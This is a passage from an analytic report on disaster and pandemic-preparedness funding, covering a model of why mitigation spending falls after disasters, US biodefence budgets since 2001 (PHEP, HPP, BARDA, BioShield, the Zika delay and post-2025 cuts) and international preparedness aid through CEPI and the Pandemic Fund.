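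The problem with this formula is that it assumes a unit of mitigation cuts the probability of disaster by the same amount whether the danger is high or low. Under that assumption, voters have little reason to want more mitigation when they are more afraid. Cutting the probability from 20% to 19% avoids the same expected loss as cutting it from 10% to 9%, so the right side of the formula should be close to zero.

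The July revision, *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (2026), deals with this by introducing κ₂, which measures how much more probability a unit of mitigation removes as the hazard grows. In the simplest case, where utility is logarithmic and voters care only about its expected value, the revised condition for mitigation to fall is approximately

ωδAK₀ / C₀² > (1 + θ)ψβακ₂δ

Here AK₀ is output before the disaster, C₀ is consumption after it, and ω is the share of the squeeze that still falls on mitigation after the government adjusts reconstruction. Galanis and colleagues put ω at about one half.

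Severity now cancels out, because a disaster twice as bad roughly doubles both the squeeze and the demand. Severity alone therefore doesn't determine whether mitigation rises or falls. Very severe disasters may still make one effect larger than the other, because C₀ shrinks and each further loss hurts more than the last. The revision compares only the direct effects and doesn't establish whether the full response is an increase or a decrease, so it makes a weaker claim about severity than the April paper did.

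For a warning shot, the two δ's are different quantities. The one on the left is the loss the country has just suffered, and the one on the right is the loss it fears next time. After a near miss, the first is almost zero, but the second may be enormous. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a warning that causes little damage to reduce mitigation, although officials busy with the immediate crisis may still neglect prevention.

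The squeeze can also outlast the fear, since rebuilding a country's capital takes longer than fear takes to fade. Suppose that fear adds 20 to mitigation funding at first and keeps 60% of its effect each year, while the squeeze subtracts 10 and keeps 90%. Funding starts 10 above the baseline, is 3 above it after a year, falls slightly below it after two years, and is more than 4 below it after five. This is worse than panic and neglect because funding stays below the baseline for years.

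The evidence for the model is thin. Galanis and colleagues studied a series of storms that hit Western Europe in early 1990. They selected the four countries where the number of climate-related disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the national average, which were Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark. None of the 16 countries in the study had passed a climate mitigation law in the 1980s. From 1990 to 2000, the four had on average 0.3 fewer such laws than the other twelve, and they passed none until 1997.

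This result counts laws rather than money, and the difference is less than one law per country. When the researchers included more countries by lowering the threshold to three standard deviations, the estimate became positive and was not statistically significant. They also tested false start dates for the shock. For laws and policies together, the estimates for 1991 to 1996 were almost the same size as the one for 1990, although they became less precise, so the timing doesn't clearly link the change to the storms. Extra damage in the four countries averaged only about 0.12% of GDP a year over the decade, which seems too little to stop a parliament from passing a law.

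The researchers call the episode an illustration rather than a test. They also cite Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021), who found across 85 countries that the frequency and severity of natural hazards were generally unrelated to improvements in policies to reduce disaster risk. This finding is a good reason to doubt that worse disasters reliably produce more prevention, but it doesn't show that a lack of resources is the cause.

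### Repeated events

Repeated events could build support for prevention, or people could get used to them. In Gallagher's data, communities that flooded again had the same spike and decline in insurance as before, so there was no sign that people had got used to floods. The effects of floods can also overlap if they come often enough. If each flood raised take-up by 9% and the effect shrank by one percentage point a year, 3% would remain after six years, and a second flood then would raise the total to about 12%. The same hazard might therefore produce a lasting increase where floods are frequent and a brief one where they are rare, even though people forget at the same rate in both places.

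*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compared a year of Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six before COVID-19, six during it and six after. Public attention was significantly lower for the hurricanes during and after the pandemic than for those before it. The proposed explanation is that the pandemic brought a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation, which made people less responsive to other disasters and to the stories campaigners tell about them.

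This is weak evidence that repetition causes numbing. Each group had only six storms, and storms differ greatly in size and in where they land. Interest could have been lower during the pandemic simply because people had something else to worry about. The decline afterwards is harder to explain that way, but search habits and news sources also changed over those years. Searches also measure attention rather than money.

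If numbing limits funding, each event of the same kind would bring in less money than the one before, even in a year with no other crisis. If competition limits it, an event during another crisis would bring in less money than usual, but events after that crisis would bring in the usual amount. A campaigner could therefore wait for a competing crisis to pass, but waiting would do little to reduce numbing.

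### When a decline is reasonable

It sometimes makes sense to spend less after the first year, although campaigners often treat any fall in funding as neglect. The most useful purchases tend to come first. If a country needs a laboratory that costs $100 million to build and $20 million a year to run, it should spend $120 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. Funding falls by 83%, but the laboratory is still fully funded. Spending early also makes sense after a flood or an earthquake, because strengthening a building costs less during rebuilding than afterwards.

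The risk may also have fallen, perhaps because the early purchases worked. Even if the risk hasn't changed, a sensible person may raise their estimate of it after an event and lower it after some quiet years. Suppose we estimate the yearly risk by dividing the number of recorded events by the number of years. With one event in 20 years the estimate is 5%, and another event the next year raises it to 9.5% (2 in 21). With ten events in 200 years the estimate is also 5%, but another event the next year raises it only to 5.5% (11 in 201). Someone who knows little about a hazard should therefore react much more strongly to a single event than someone with a long record.

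In both cases the estimate returns to 5% after 19 more quiet years. On this simple method, a rational decline takes about as long as the usual gap between events. For a pandemic that comes every few decades, three quiet years are little evidence that the danger has passed. If preparedness funding collapses within three years, something else must explain it, such as completed purchases, expired money or forgetting.

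The best way to tell a reasonable decline from neglect is to look at what the funder cut. A funder can reasonably stop paying builders once the laboratory is finished, but it is usually neglect to stop paying the technicians, or to let a stockpile expire while the danger it was for remains. The return on further spending also matters. If a dollar of US disaster preparedness really saved about $15 on average, many useful purchases probably remained, though the average doesn't show how much the next dollar would have saved.

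The mechanisms would produce different paths for mitigation funding, but some of the paths look alike in a short series of budgets. The last column gives other evidence that would help distinguish the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Predicted path of mitigation funding | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fading beliefs | A quick rise and a gradual decline over several years | Private precautions and public concern decline at the same time |
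| Voters' rewards | A small rise beside a large surge in response funding | Politicians claim credit for relief but rarely for prevention |
| Policy window | A burst of new programmes, then few more | The new programmes match proposals from before the event |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Either almost no change or a large, lasting step | The budget had hardly moved despite years of warnings |
| Expiring emergency money | A high level for a limited time, then a sudden drop | The drop comes on the expiry date, whatever the level of concern |
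| Resource squeeze | A small rise or a fall, possibly below the baseline for years | Reconstruction takes the money, and the worst-hit places cut mitigation most |
| Numbing | A smaller surge after each similar event | Surges shrink even when no other crisis competes for attention |
| Competing crises | A small surge while another crisis lasts | Later events bring surges of the usual size |
| Rational decline | A fall to the level of running costs, which then holds | One-off purchases end, but staff and maintenance keep their funding |

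## United States budgets for biological threats since 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Annual federal spending on defence against biological weapons rose from a little over $1 billion before the attacks to more than $5 billion two years later. Total spending then stayed far above its old level, although public health officials often describe this later period as one of neglect, and for some programmes they have good reason.

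The years below are US fiscal years, which start on 1 October of the previous calendar year. The 2001 anthrax letters therefore arrived just as fiscal 2002 was beginning.

### The total

Neither the White House budget office nor Congress tracks programmes against biological threats as a whole, according to Watson and Watson (2017) in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, so outside researchers have had to work out the total by adding up budget lines from about ten departments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* covers 2001 to 2008. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) gives yearly figures from 2006 to 2014. The table leaves out the Postal Service's one-off costs and Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines that Congress financed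 through a few large appropriations.

| Fiscal year | Center for Arms Control ($bn) | Sell and Watson ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.15 | |
| 2002 | 4.38 | |
| 2003 | 5.60 | |
| 2004 | 6.32 | |
| 2005 | 6.54 | |
| 2006 | 6.72 | 5.84 |
| 2007 | 6.22 (estimate) | 5.49 |
| 2008 | 6.77 (request) | 5.46 |
| 2009 | | 6.00 |
| 2010 | | 5.65 |
| 2011 | | 5.73 |
| 2012 | | 5.56 |
| 2013 | | 5.86 (estimate) |
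| 2014 | | 6.44 (request) |

The two counts differ by almost $900 million in 2006 because they include different programmes, so reading from one column to the other would produce a false drop. Joining them at 2006 and adjusting for consumer prices gives a rough continuous series. On that series, about 79% of the surge above the 2001 level remained in 2012, which is a strong ratchet effect.

With BioShield included, Sell and Watson's total rises from $5.5 billion in 2008 to $8.2 billion in 2009, the year of the H1N1 influenza pandemic. The increase has almost nothing to do with H1N1. The 2009 total includes $2.2 billion of BioShield money that Congress had approved in a law for fiscal 2004 and scheduled for release in 2009, and both counts exclude money solely for pandemic influenza. The $300 million increase in 2013 is partly an accounting change, since about $125 million of it appeared in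 one National Guard line when the Army moved other units' funds there.

After 2014 the same researchers' yearly papers counted a wider field, "health security", which also includes chemical, nuclear and radiological threats and general disaster preparedness. Watson and Watson put health security funding at $12.9 billion for 2017, almost $800 million less than the year before, but that figure relied on a budget proposal. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017) reported a proposed cut of $1.25 billion, or 9%, which implies that the 2017 total was nearer $14 billion. The centre's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) reported a request of $13.6 billion, $636 million below the 2018 level. That puts the 2018 total at about $14.2 billion, so the cut proposed for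 2018 had apparently not happened. The budget requests suggested a decline that the later totals don't show, although changes in what the researchers counted may explain some of the difference.

### What Congress voted after each event

The funding record for six events comes from White House emergency requests and the laws that followed. The delay is the time from each request to the president's signature.

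| Event | Request | Voted | Delay | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | $1.5bn | $2.9bn | 85 days | Mitigation |
| Avian influenza, 2005 | $7.1bn | $6.1bn in two laws | 59 days for the first $3.8bn, 226 for the rest | Mitigation |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | $1.5bn at first, later much more | $7.7bn, most of it available only if needed | About 8 weeks | Response |
| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2bn | $5.4bn | 41 days | Response, with a sizeable mitigation part |
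| Zika, 2016 | $1.9bn | $1.1bn | 220 days | Response |
| COVID-19, 2020 (first law) | $2.5bn | $8.3bn | 11 days | Response |

The last column is a judgement, because the laws did not divide the money this way. The judgement is easy for the anthrax letters. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, $1.1 billion of the money voted in January 2002 went to upgrading preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Much of the rest bought medicines and smallpox vaccine. The attack left few patients to treat. The Postal Service bore the largest cost of responding, and received $762 million over 2001 and 2002, partly for decontamination and partly to protect the mail against another attack.

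Almost all of the avian influenza money was for mitigation, because the pandemic it was meant to address had not happened. By late 2005 the H5N1 virus had killed several dozen people in Asia and nobody in the United States. President Bush asked for money to expand vaccine production, stockpile antiviral drugs and help states plan. Congress approved a little over half the request within two months and most of the rest the following June.

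Mitigation therefore did best after two events that had done relatively little damage in the United States. This fits the model by Galanis and colleagues, in which a costly disaster leaves less money for prevention, but two cases are weak support. Ebola also did little damage there, yet it brought mostly response funding. In addition, the anthrax letters and the influenza request both came within a few years of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress was unusually willing to pay for protection against threats to the country.

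In the other four cases the government was fighting an outbreak, and most of the money went to that response. The H1N1 law paid largely for vaccine against the virus already spreading. The Ebola law paid for treatment and containment in West Africa and for precautions in the United States, but it also set aside about $600 million for CDC, or 11% of the total, to help other countries detect and stop future outbreaks. The share for mitigation is larger if it includes vaccine development and training for American hospitals.

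A small part of the Ebola money became regular annual funding. The government used it to set up regional treatment centres for the most dangerous infections and a national centre to train hospital staff. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the federal office for medical preparedness, still funds these centres. Its operating plan (ASPR, 2026) allots them a combined $28.5 million a year, about 0.5 per cent of the 2014 sum.

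Even a small fraction of COVID-19 funding exceeded the usual preparedness budget. A March 2021 law included about $7.7 billion for public health workers, roughly ten times the yearly grants to states for emergency preparedness. But the funding was temporary. Duff, Heisler and Nicchitta of the Congressional Research Service explain that the government put much of the pandemic money for health agencies through an emergency account that it often uses for one-time spending.

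### Seven months for Zika

Congress took longest over Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe brain defects in babies whose mothers catch it during pregnancy. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 1 February 2016. The White House announced a week later that it would request funding, and on 22 February it formally asked Congress for about $1.9 billion, which it wanted before the mosquito season.

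Leading Republicans on the House appropriations committee replied that the administration should first use the remaining Ebola money. On 6 April the administration moved $589 million to Zika, including $510 million from Ebola accounts. By then the epidemic in West Africa was nearly over, so much of the unspent Ebola money was for longer-term work, such as building laboratories and surveillance in countries where another outbreak might start. CDC also took about $44 million from preparedness grants due to states that summer.

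In May the Senate approved $1.1 billion for Zika, and the House approved $622 million, which it offset with cuts elsewhere, including to Ebola funds. Negotiators then agreed on $1.1 billion, but Republicans added conditions that would have kept the money from some clinics run by Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception and abortion. Since Zika can spread through sex and harms pregnancies, contraception was part of the response. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in June and again in July, and Congress left for a seven-week recess.

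On 29 July 2016, Florida reported that mosquitoes in Miami were spreading Zika. Two weeks later the administration moved another $81 million, including $34 million from other research at the National Institutes of Health, to keep vaccine work going. Congress passed $1.1 billion as part of a stopgap budget law, without the disputed conditions, and President Obama signed it on 29 September, as the mosquito season was ending in much of the country. By then the administration had moved at least $670 million, about 60% of what Congress provided.

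Congress was slow to fund the Zika response in 2016 because members disagreed over where the money would come from and which clinics could have it. Doubts about the disease played little part, since majorities in both chambers had voted for some money by May. Emergency bills attract other disputes because they are hard to vote against. Unspent Ebola money also weakened the case for acting quickly. A programme that spends slowly, perhaps for good reasons, risks losing its money to the next emergency.

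The government had made a similar transfer in 2009, when it moved $137 million of BioShield money to pandemic influenza. In February 2020, the White House proposed taking $535 million of its first COVID-19 request, which totaled $2.5 billion, from Ebola money, but Congress provided new money instead. Congress had by then created a reserve that CDC could use at the start of an outbreak, to reduce the need for such transfers. Conron, writing for the Global Health Technologies Coalition, an advocacy group, reported an initial $50 million for it in the 2019 budget. That is less than a tenth of what the administration moved to Zika in April 2016, so the reserve can help fund a response until Congress passes a supplemental appropriation, but can't replace one.

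### Two grant programmes in constant dollars

The anthrax letters led to two grant programmes that still exist. CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) grants pay for laboratories, disease investigators and emergency planners in state and local health departments. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) helps hospitals and ambulance services plan and train for disasters.

The table's figures through 2005 come from the Center for Arms Control, and those for 2006 to 2014 come from Sell and Watson. The two sources' PHEP totals for 2001 to 2005 match at $3,783 million. The 2023 figures come from Trust for America's Health (2024), an advocacy group for public health funding, and from its *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)* (2024). The 2026 figures come from the group's yearly report, *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026). The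 constant-dollar columns use the US consumer price index, with an assumed price rise of 8% from 2023 to 2026.

| Fiscal year | PHEP ($m) | PHEP in 2023 dollars | HPP ($m) | HPP in 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 67 | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| 2002 | 940 | 1,590 | 135 | 230 |
| 2003 | 939 | 1,550 | 514 | 850 |
| 2004 | 918 | 1,480 | 515 | 830 |
| 2005 | 919 | 1,430 | 487 | 760 |
| 2006 | 823 | 1,240 | 474 | 720 |
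| 2007 | 767 | 1,130 | 474 | 700 |
| 2008 | 746 | 1,060 | 423 | 600 |
| 2009 | 747 | 1,060 | 394 | 560 |
| 2010 | 761 | 1,060 | 417 | 580 |
| 2011 | 664 | 900 | 375 | 510 |
| 2012 | 657 | 870 | 375 | 500 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 666 | 870 | 377 | 490 |
| 2014 (request) | 658 | 850 | 255 | 330 |
| 2023 | 735 | 735 | 305 | 305 |
| 2026 | 735 | 680 | 307 | 285 |

Measured against a flat 2001 baseline, PHEP retained 69% of its surge after five years, 51% after ten, 42% by 2023 and 38% by 2026. HPP peaked a year later and retained 70% of its surge after five years and 58% after ten. It then lost about a third of its remaining budget in 2014, and by 2026 it retained about 33% of the surge. The later HPP figures overstate what the program retained because they cover a wider budget line. According to ASPR's plan, only $240 million of the $307 million goes to the HPP agreements, which is equivalent to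 retaining 26% of the surge.

Much of this decline came from inflation rather than from votes to cut the budget. PHEP's budget in current dollars was 22% lower in 2026 than in 2002, but it bought 57% less. In 2023, PHEP retained 42% of its surge after adjusting for inflation, compared with 77% before adjusting. Congress gave PHEP $735 million in both 2023 and 2026, but rising prices reduced what the grants could buy by about 7%.

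The half-life formula fits the PHEP record quite well up to 2023. Fitting it to the figures for 2002, 2012 and 2023 divides the excess funding into a temporary part with a half-life of a little over four years and a permanent step of about $590 million a year in 2023 dollars. The fitted curve gives an excess of about $970 million for 2007, close to the actual $1,010 million. But by 2026 the excess had fallen to about $570 million, below the step that the formula treats as permanent. A base budget that Congress renews at the same dollar amount keeps losing value to inflation, so a forecast that treats the step as fixed will be too high in the long run.

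Funding for Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) has fallen by about half after inflation since 2003, as Trust for America's Health reports. But 2003 was near the peak, and PHEP still has about six times as much money after inflation as it had in the year before the anthrax letters. The Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) has lost nearly two-thirds of its value since its peak in 2003 or 2004. Bio.News, a biotechnology industry site, relayed the group's finding as a loss since 2002, but HPP received only $135 million that year and has grown slightly since then.

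Some of the early decline may have been reasonable. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes a "brief surge of laboratory spending" after 2001, in which many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories upgraded equipment and computer networks. States did not need to repeat all of those purchases every year. But they also took on running costs by hiring staff and keeping laboratories available around the clock, and funding kept falling long after any first round of purchases would have ended. The deepest cut to HPP came in 2014, a few months before a Dallas hospital sent home a man with Ebola. He later died, and two of the hospital's nurses caught the disease. The cut may not have caused the hospital's mistakes, but they suggest that hospitals had not finished preparing.

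### Lines that grew

While the grants shrank, the government spent more on medical products. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take vaccines, drugs and diagnostics through the expensive later stages of testing. Project BioShield buys the resulting products, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them along with other medical supplies.

| Budget line | 2006 | 2012 | 2026 | Change from 2006 to 2026 after inflation |
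|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEP grants | $823m | $657m | $735m | −45% |
| HPP | $474m | $375m | $307m | −60% |
| National stockpile | $474m | $534m | $1.0bn | +29% |
| BARDA | $54m | $415m | $1.1bn | About twelve times as much |

(BARDA did not exist in 2006, so its first figure is for the research fund that it took over.)

Congress funded BioShield in an unusual way, giving it $5.6 billion in a single law and spreading the money over ten years. Later Congresses could still take money out, but they did not have to vote for new funding every year. This protected the programme during its difficult early years. Its largest contract, $878 million for a new anthrax vaccine, collapsed in December 2006. By the middle of 2007, according to the Center for Arms Control, the government had committed only about $1.05 billion of the $3.4 billion available up to 2008. Under a yearly budget, a programme with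 so much unspent money would have been an obvious target for cuts.

The reserve also paid for BARDA's growth. Sell and Watson list transfers from BioShield to BARDA of $275 million in 2009, $305 million in 2010 and $415 million a year by the end. In 2014 the administration requested BARDA's $415 million as ordinary new funding, along with $250 million to continue BioShield. The one-off sum had thus supported a new agency until it could compete for its own yearly budget. BioShield received $850 million in 2026, which is close to its average for the first ten years after adjusting for inflation.

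These budget lines probably lasted partly because they buy physical products. Vaccines and drugs in a stockpile expire, so the stockpile visibly shrinks if purchases stop, and a company that has built a factory for one customer has a strong reason to lobby that customer. Each new outbreak also renews support for the spending, because people ask where the vaccine is, while few ask whether the county health department had enough planners.

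Sell and Watson found that 88% of the proposed 2014 budget was for programmes with purposes beyond biodefence. They also found that spending on such programmes fell by 2% in current dollars from 2006 to 2012, while spending on purely biological defence fell by 29%. But a broader purpose did not protect every programme. Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) and the Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) both count as broad, and funding for each fell by about 20% over the same years.

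The grants also had supporters. Every state receives them, and when the administration proposed ending HPP in 2025, officials in states run by both parties defended it. In Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful* (2025), a spokesman for the Texas health department said the state had received more than $20 million from HPP that year and was unlikely to be able to replace it soon. Support of this kind has been effective at preventing abolition but not at keeping funding in line with inflation. Supporters have much less to fight when a budget stays at $735 million than when someone proposes ending the programme.

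Funding to stop governments and terrorists from acquiring biological weapons grew without any new attack, though it remained small. The Center for Arms Control counted it separately from funding to prepare for an attack and found that it rose from $40 million in 2001 to $122 million in 2007, making up less than 2% of all spending in the period. The Defense Department's part of this work then expanded into a programme to secure dangerous pathogens and improve laboratories abroad, which had $230 million in 2012. So even after a deliberate attack, most mitigation funding went to limiting the harm from another one.

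### The plans of 2021 and 2022

The size of an event does not by itself determine mitigation funding. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans but did not bring far more funding than the anthrax letters did, although the Biden administration tried to obtain it. In September 2021 the White House published a plan for $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, with the largest part for faster vaccine development, and compared the plan's ambition to that of the Apollo programme. The administration hoped that Congress would provide the first $15 billion to $20 billion in the large social spending bill then under negotiation. The House passed a version in November with about $10 billion for pandemic preparedness and public health together, but the Senate never passed it.

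The administration asked for more the following spring, when its 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years. The request was outside the yearly appropriations process so that agencies would not have to seek the money again each year, but Congress provided none of it.

The budget law of December 2022 included a pandemic bill that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and changed the powers of several agencies, but most of the bill's provisions came with little money. The same law raised the combined yearly budgets of PHEP, HPP, BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile by about $400 million, with over half of the increase going to BARDA. The increase was about 2% of the average of $17.6 billion a year that the administration had requested.

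Conditions differed from 2002 in several ways. Congress had already voted trillions of dollars for relief, and members who were tired of pandemic spending could point to money agencies had not yet spent. The parties disagreed about masks, vaccines and the origin of the virus, while in 2001 they had agreed about terrorism. The administration also put its first request into a bill that only one party supported. The resource squeeze is only one of these explanations, and they are hard to separate with a single case.

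Spending limits then made catching up harder. In June 2023, an agreement to raise the federal debt limit canceled more than $25 billion in unspent pandemic money and capped ordinary appropriations for two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, the 2025 spending law gave the group of departments that includes health 2% more than in 2024 but 4% less than in 2023.

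"Panic and neglect" therefore describes the money that followed COVID-19 well and most of the Ebola supplemental fairly well, but it describes biodefence as a whole poorly. The five preparedness lines for 2026 total about $4 billion, which after inflation is nearly twice the entire federal biodefence budget of 2001. The state and hospital grants are better described as rising a lot and then shrinking over many years than as returning to their earlier level. Most of the lasting increase came from the events of 2001, when Congress created yearly programmes within months. Later emergencies, some of them much larger, added comparatively little to those programmes.

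### Cuts since 2025

In late March 2025 the health department announced that it was taking back about $11.4 billion of pandemic-era money that CDC had awarded to states and other recipients, on the grounds that the pandemic was over. McKillop and colleagues report that $8.9 billion came from one programme for laboratories and disease surveillance. The department treated the money as leftover response funding, but state officials were also using it for mitigation, since the laboratories that tested for COVID-19 also test for measles and avian influenza. Courts blocked the terminations for the states that sued, but the cases were still unresolved at the end of the year.

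The administration also cancelled contracts for medical products, which until then had been the safest part of the budget. In May 2025 it ended awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for vaccines against avian and other pandemic influenza. In August it began closing 22 BARDA projects on messenger-RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million in total. Companies had developed this type of vaccine fastest against COVID-19, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that it worked poorly against respiratory infections, a claim that most vaccine researchers reject. BARDA's appropriation did not fall by the same amount. Appropriations alone do not show the change, because Congress decides how much BARDA receives but officials decide most of what it buys.

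For 2026, the administration proposed cutting CDC's budget from $9.2 billion to $4.3 billion, according to the Association of Schools and Programs of Public Health. It also wanted to eliminate the Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP), Infection Control Today (2025) reported. Congress rejected both proposals. The law President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 left CDC's budget almost unchanged and kept HPP and the Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) program at about their previous levels.

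In 2008, the Bush administration asked for $698 million for state and local preparedness, and Congress provided $746 million. The administration also repeatedly proposed ending a programme that helped large cities prepare for mass casualties, and Congress kept restoring it. Presidents' requests are therefore a poor forecast of what these grants will receive, and the previous year's amount is a better one.

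The same amount of money may pay for less work. Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) reports that CDC had about 3,600 fewer staff in May 2026 than at the end of fiscal 2024, a fall of 28%. That left fewer people to award grants and advise the states. States also receive less than the budget lines suggest. The Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that the health department awarded almost $900 million through PHEP and HPP in 2024, while the two budget lines total about $1.04 billion.

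The request for 2027 would cut funding for the traditional work of CDC and a related agency by about $2.86 billion, or 31%, according to Trust for America's Health. It would raise spending on some kinds of disease surveillance but reduce support for state and local preparedness. McGill (2026), in *White House budget would imperil already-strained public health system*, reported in July that public health leaders hoped Congress would reject these cuts too. If it does and PHEP stays at $735 million, inflation of 3% would still reduce the grants' purchasing power by about $20 million. A larger drop may come when the last of the pandemic money, a five-year CDC grant, ends in November 2027. The grant was funded mostly by the law of March 2021, and health departments have used it to pay for staff and data systems that help against any disease.

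## International funding for pandemic preparedness after Ebola and COVID-19

Donors spent far more on pandemic preparedness when COVID-19 arrived, then cut that spending by more than two-fifths within three years, before the general aid cuts of 2025. Low-income countries can rarely make up the difference themselves when donors cut preparedness aid. They spend less than a thirtieth as much per person on preventing and preparing for pandemics as rich countries do, and about 80% of that money comes from abroad, according to OECD estimates reported in 2026 by El Balad, an Egyptian news site.

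### Preparedness aid and response aid

Aid for pandemic preparedness peaked at over $1 billion in 2020 and was 43.6% lower by 2023, according to *Financing Global Health 2023* (2024), a report by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME's estimates of health aid, which go back to 1990, track payments rather than pledges and count aid for fighting COVID-19 separately from preparedness aid.

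The table combines several editions of IHME's estimates. The 2020 figures for response and for all health aid come from an early study, *Tracking development assistance for health and for COVID-19* (2021), and are in 2020 dollars. Most of the other figures are in 2022 dollars.

| Year | Preparedness | COVID-19 response | All health aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 (yearly average) | about $0.16bn | none | |
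| 2019 | | none | $48.3bn |
| 2020 | over $1bn | $13.7bn | $54.8bn |
| 2021 | about $0.8bn | $39.5bn | $84.0bn |
| 2023 | about $0.56bn | $12.4bn | $64.6bn |

Think Global Health reported $6.5 billion in preparedness aid for 1990 to 2021, and Micah and colleagues found a total of $1.8 billion for 2020 and 2021. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves $4.7 billion for the thirty years before COVID-19. Subtracting the 2020 figure from the two-year total leaves about $0.8 billion for 2021. Preparedness aid was probably well above the thirty-year average by 2019, because health aid as a whole had more than tripled in the 2000s. The calculations below use an assumed range of $200 million to $400 million for 2019.

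Aid for pandemic preparedness was already falling in 2021, while aid for pandemic response nearly tripled. By 2023 donors were still spending about 22 times as much on COVID-19 as on preparing for another pandemic.

Preparedness received about 1.6% of health aid in 2020, using the early total and allowing for inflation. IHME describes the 2020 share as less than 1%, but its own totals rule this out, because $1 billion would have been 1.2% of health aid even in 2021, the record year for health aid. The share fell to about 0.9% in 2023, close to its average of just under 1% for 1990 to 2021, although donors were probably still spending more dollars on preparedness than before the pandemic.

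Very little preparedness funding went directly to the poorest countries. Micah and colleagues found that low-income countries received an average of $14 per person in health aid in 2020, including $4 for the COVID-19 response and 4 cents for preparedness. These countries have roughly 700 million people, so their preparedness aid totaled less than $30 million. International bodies handled most of the rest. In 2023 the main channels were United Nations agencies, especially the World Health Organization, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI).

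The line between preparedness and response is also less clear than it appears in the table. If a donor paid for a laboratory in 2021 and called it a COVID-19 project, IHME's keyword search would probably have counted it as response, even if the laboratory now tests for other diseases. Preparedness spending at the height of the pandemic may therefore have been higher than estimated, and the later fall steeper.

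### Research on emerging diseases

Aid statistics leave out most medical research, because governments spend research money largely at home. The research organisation Impact Global Health tracks this spending in its G-FINDER survey. Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* reports that 44 high-income countries spent $71 billion on global health research between 2007 and 2023, and that 33% of this went to emerging infectious diseases such as Ebola and COVID-19. That is about $23 billion, or an average of $1.4 billion a year, which is more than twice what donors spent on preparedness aid in 2023.

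A seventeen-year total doesn't show how high funding peaked or how much remained afterward, so it can't be used to calculate the share retained. Research funding might fall less than aid, though, because about 90% of the $71 billion went to universities, government laboratories and other institutions in the high-income countries themselves. These institutions can lobby the governments that fund them, much as vaccine companies do in the United States, whereas a surveillance office in Malawi has no voters in a donor country. The 90% figure covers all global health research, and the share for emerging diseases alone may be different.

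### CEPI

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) began in 2017 in response to Ebola. It pays for vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics but offer companies little profit, and it aims to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. It asks donors for money in five-year rounds.

In March 2022, as the official death toll from COVID-19 reached six million, CEPI and the British government held a summit to fund a $3.5 billion plan. Thirteen countries and two foundations pledged $1.54 billion, according to *Steps Taken, a Leap Required*, an advocacy statement issued that day. This was 44% of the target.

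Devex's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* reported that CEPI had secured over $1 billion before the summit opened, including $300 million from Japan, $300 million from the Gates Foundation and Wellcome together, $211 million from Britain, and $236 million left over from its own work on COVID-19. If the $1.54 billion total includes the leftover money, new pledges came to about $1.3 billion, or 37% of the target. Several governments had pledged for less than the full five years, so the total could have grown if they renewed.

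CEPI's next plan, for 2027 to 2031, costs $3.6 billion, which is slightly more than the last one before adjusting for inflation but less after. When it launched the plan, CEPI described $1.1 billion, about 31% of the total, as secured and asked for another $2.5 billion. It was still asking for $2.5 billion when it announced support from the European Union and Singapore. Some of the secured money may again be carried over from earlier work.

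CEPI is a real addition in that it has supported more than 50 vaccine candidates and gives donors a permanent body to fund, with staff who ask for money again every five years. Peters and Hogwood expected this kind of organisation to outlast public interest. But donors have not given it the growing budget that might have been expected after COVID-19. Some may also have funded their pledges by giving less to other vaccine research, which would not appear in CEPI's accounts.

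### The Pandemic Fund

The G20 countries set up the Pandemic Fund in 2022, under Indonesia's presidency and with the World Bank as host. It gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and training. An independent panel advising the G20 had recommended that donors spend an additional $75 billion on preparedness over five years. The fund has raised far less than that, though it was never likely to raise the full amount by itself.

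| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Additional need, according to the G20 panel | $15bn a year |
| Target for the second fundraising campaign | at least $2bn |
| Pledges by the end of that campaign's main event, 2024 | $982m |
| All commitments from 2022 to March 2026 | nearly $3bn |
| Grants, first round | $338m |
| Grants, second round (2024) | $547m |
| Grants, third round (February 2026) | $500m |

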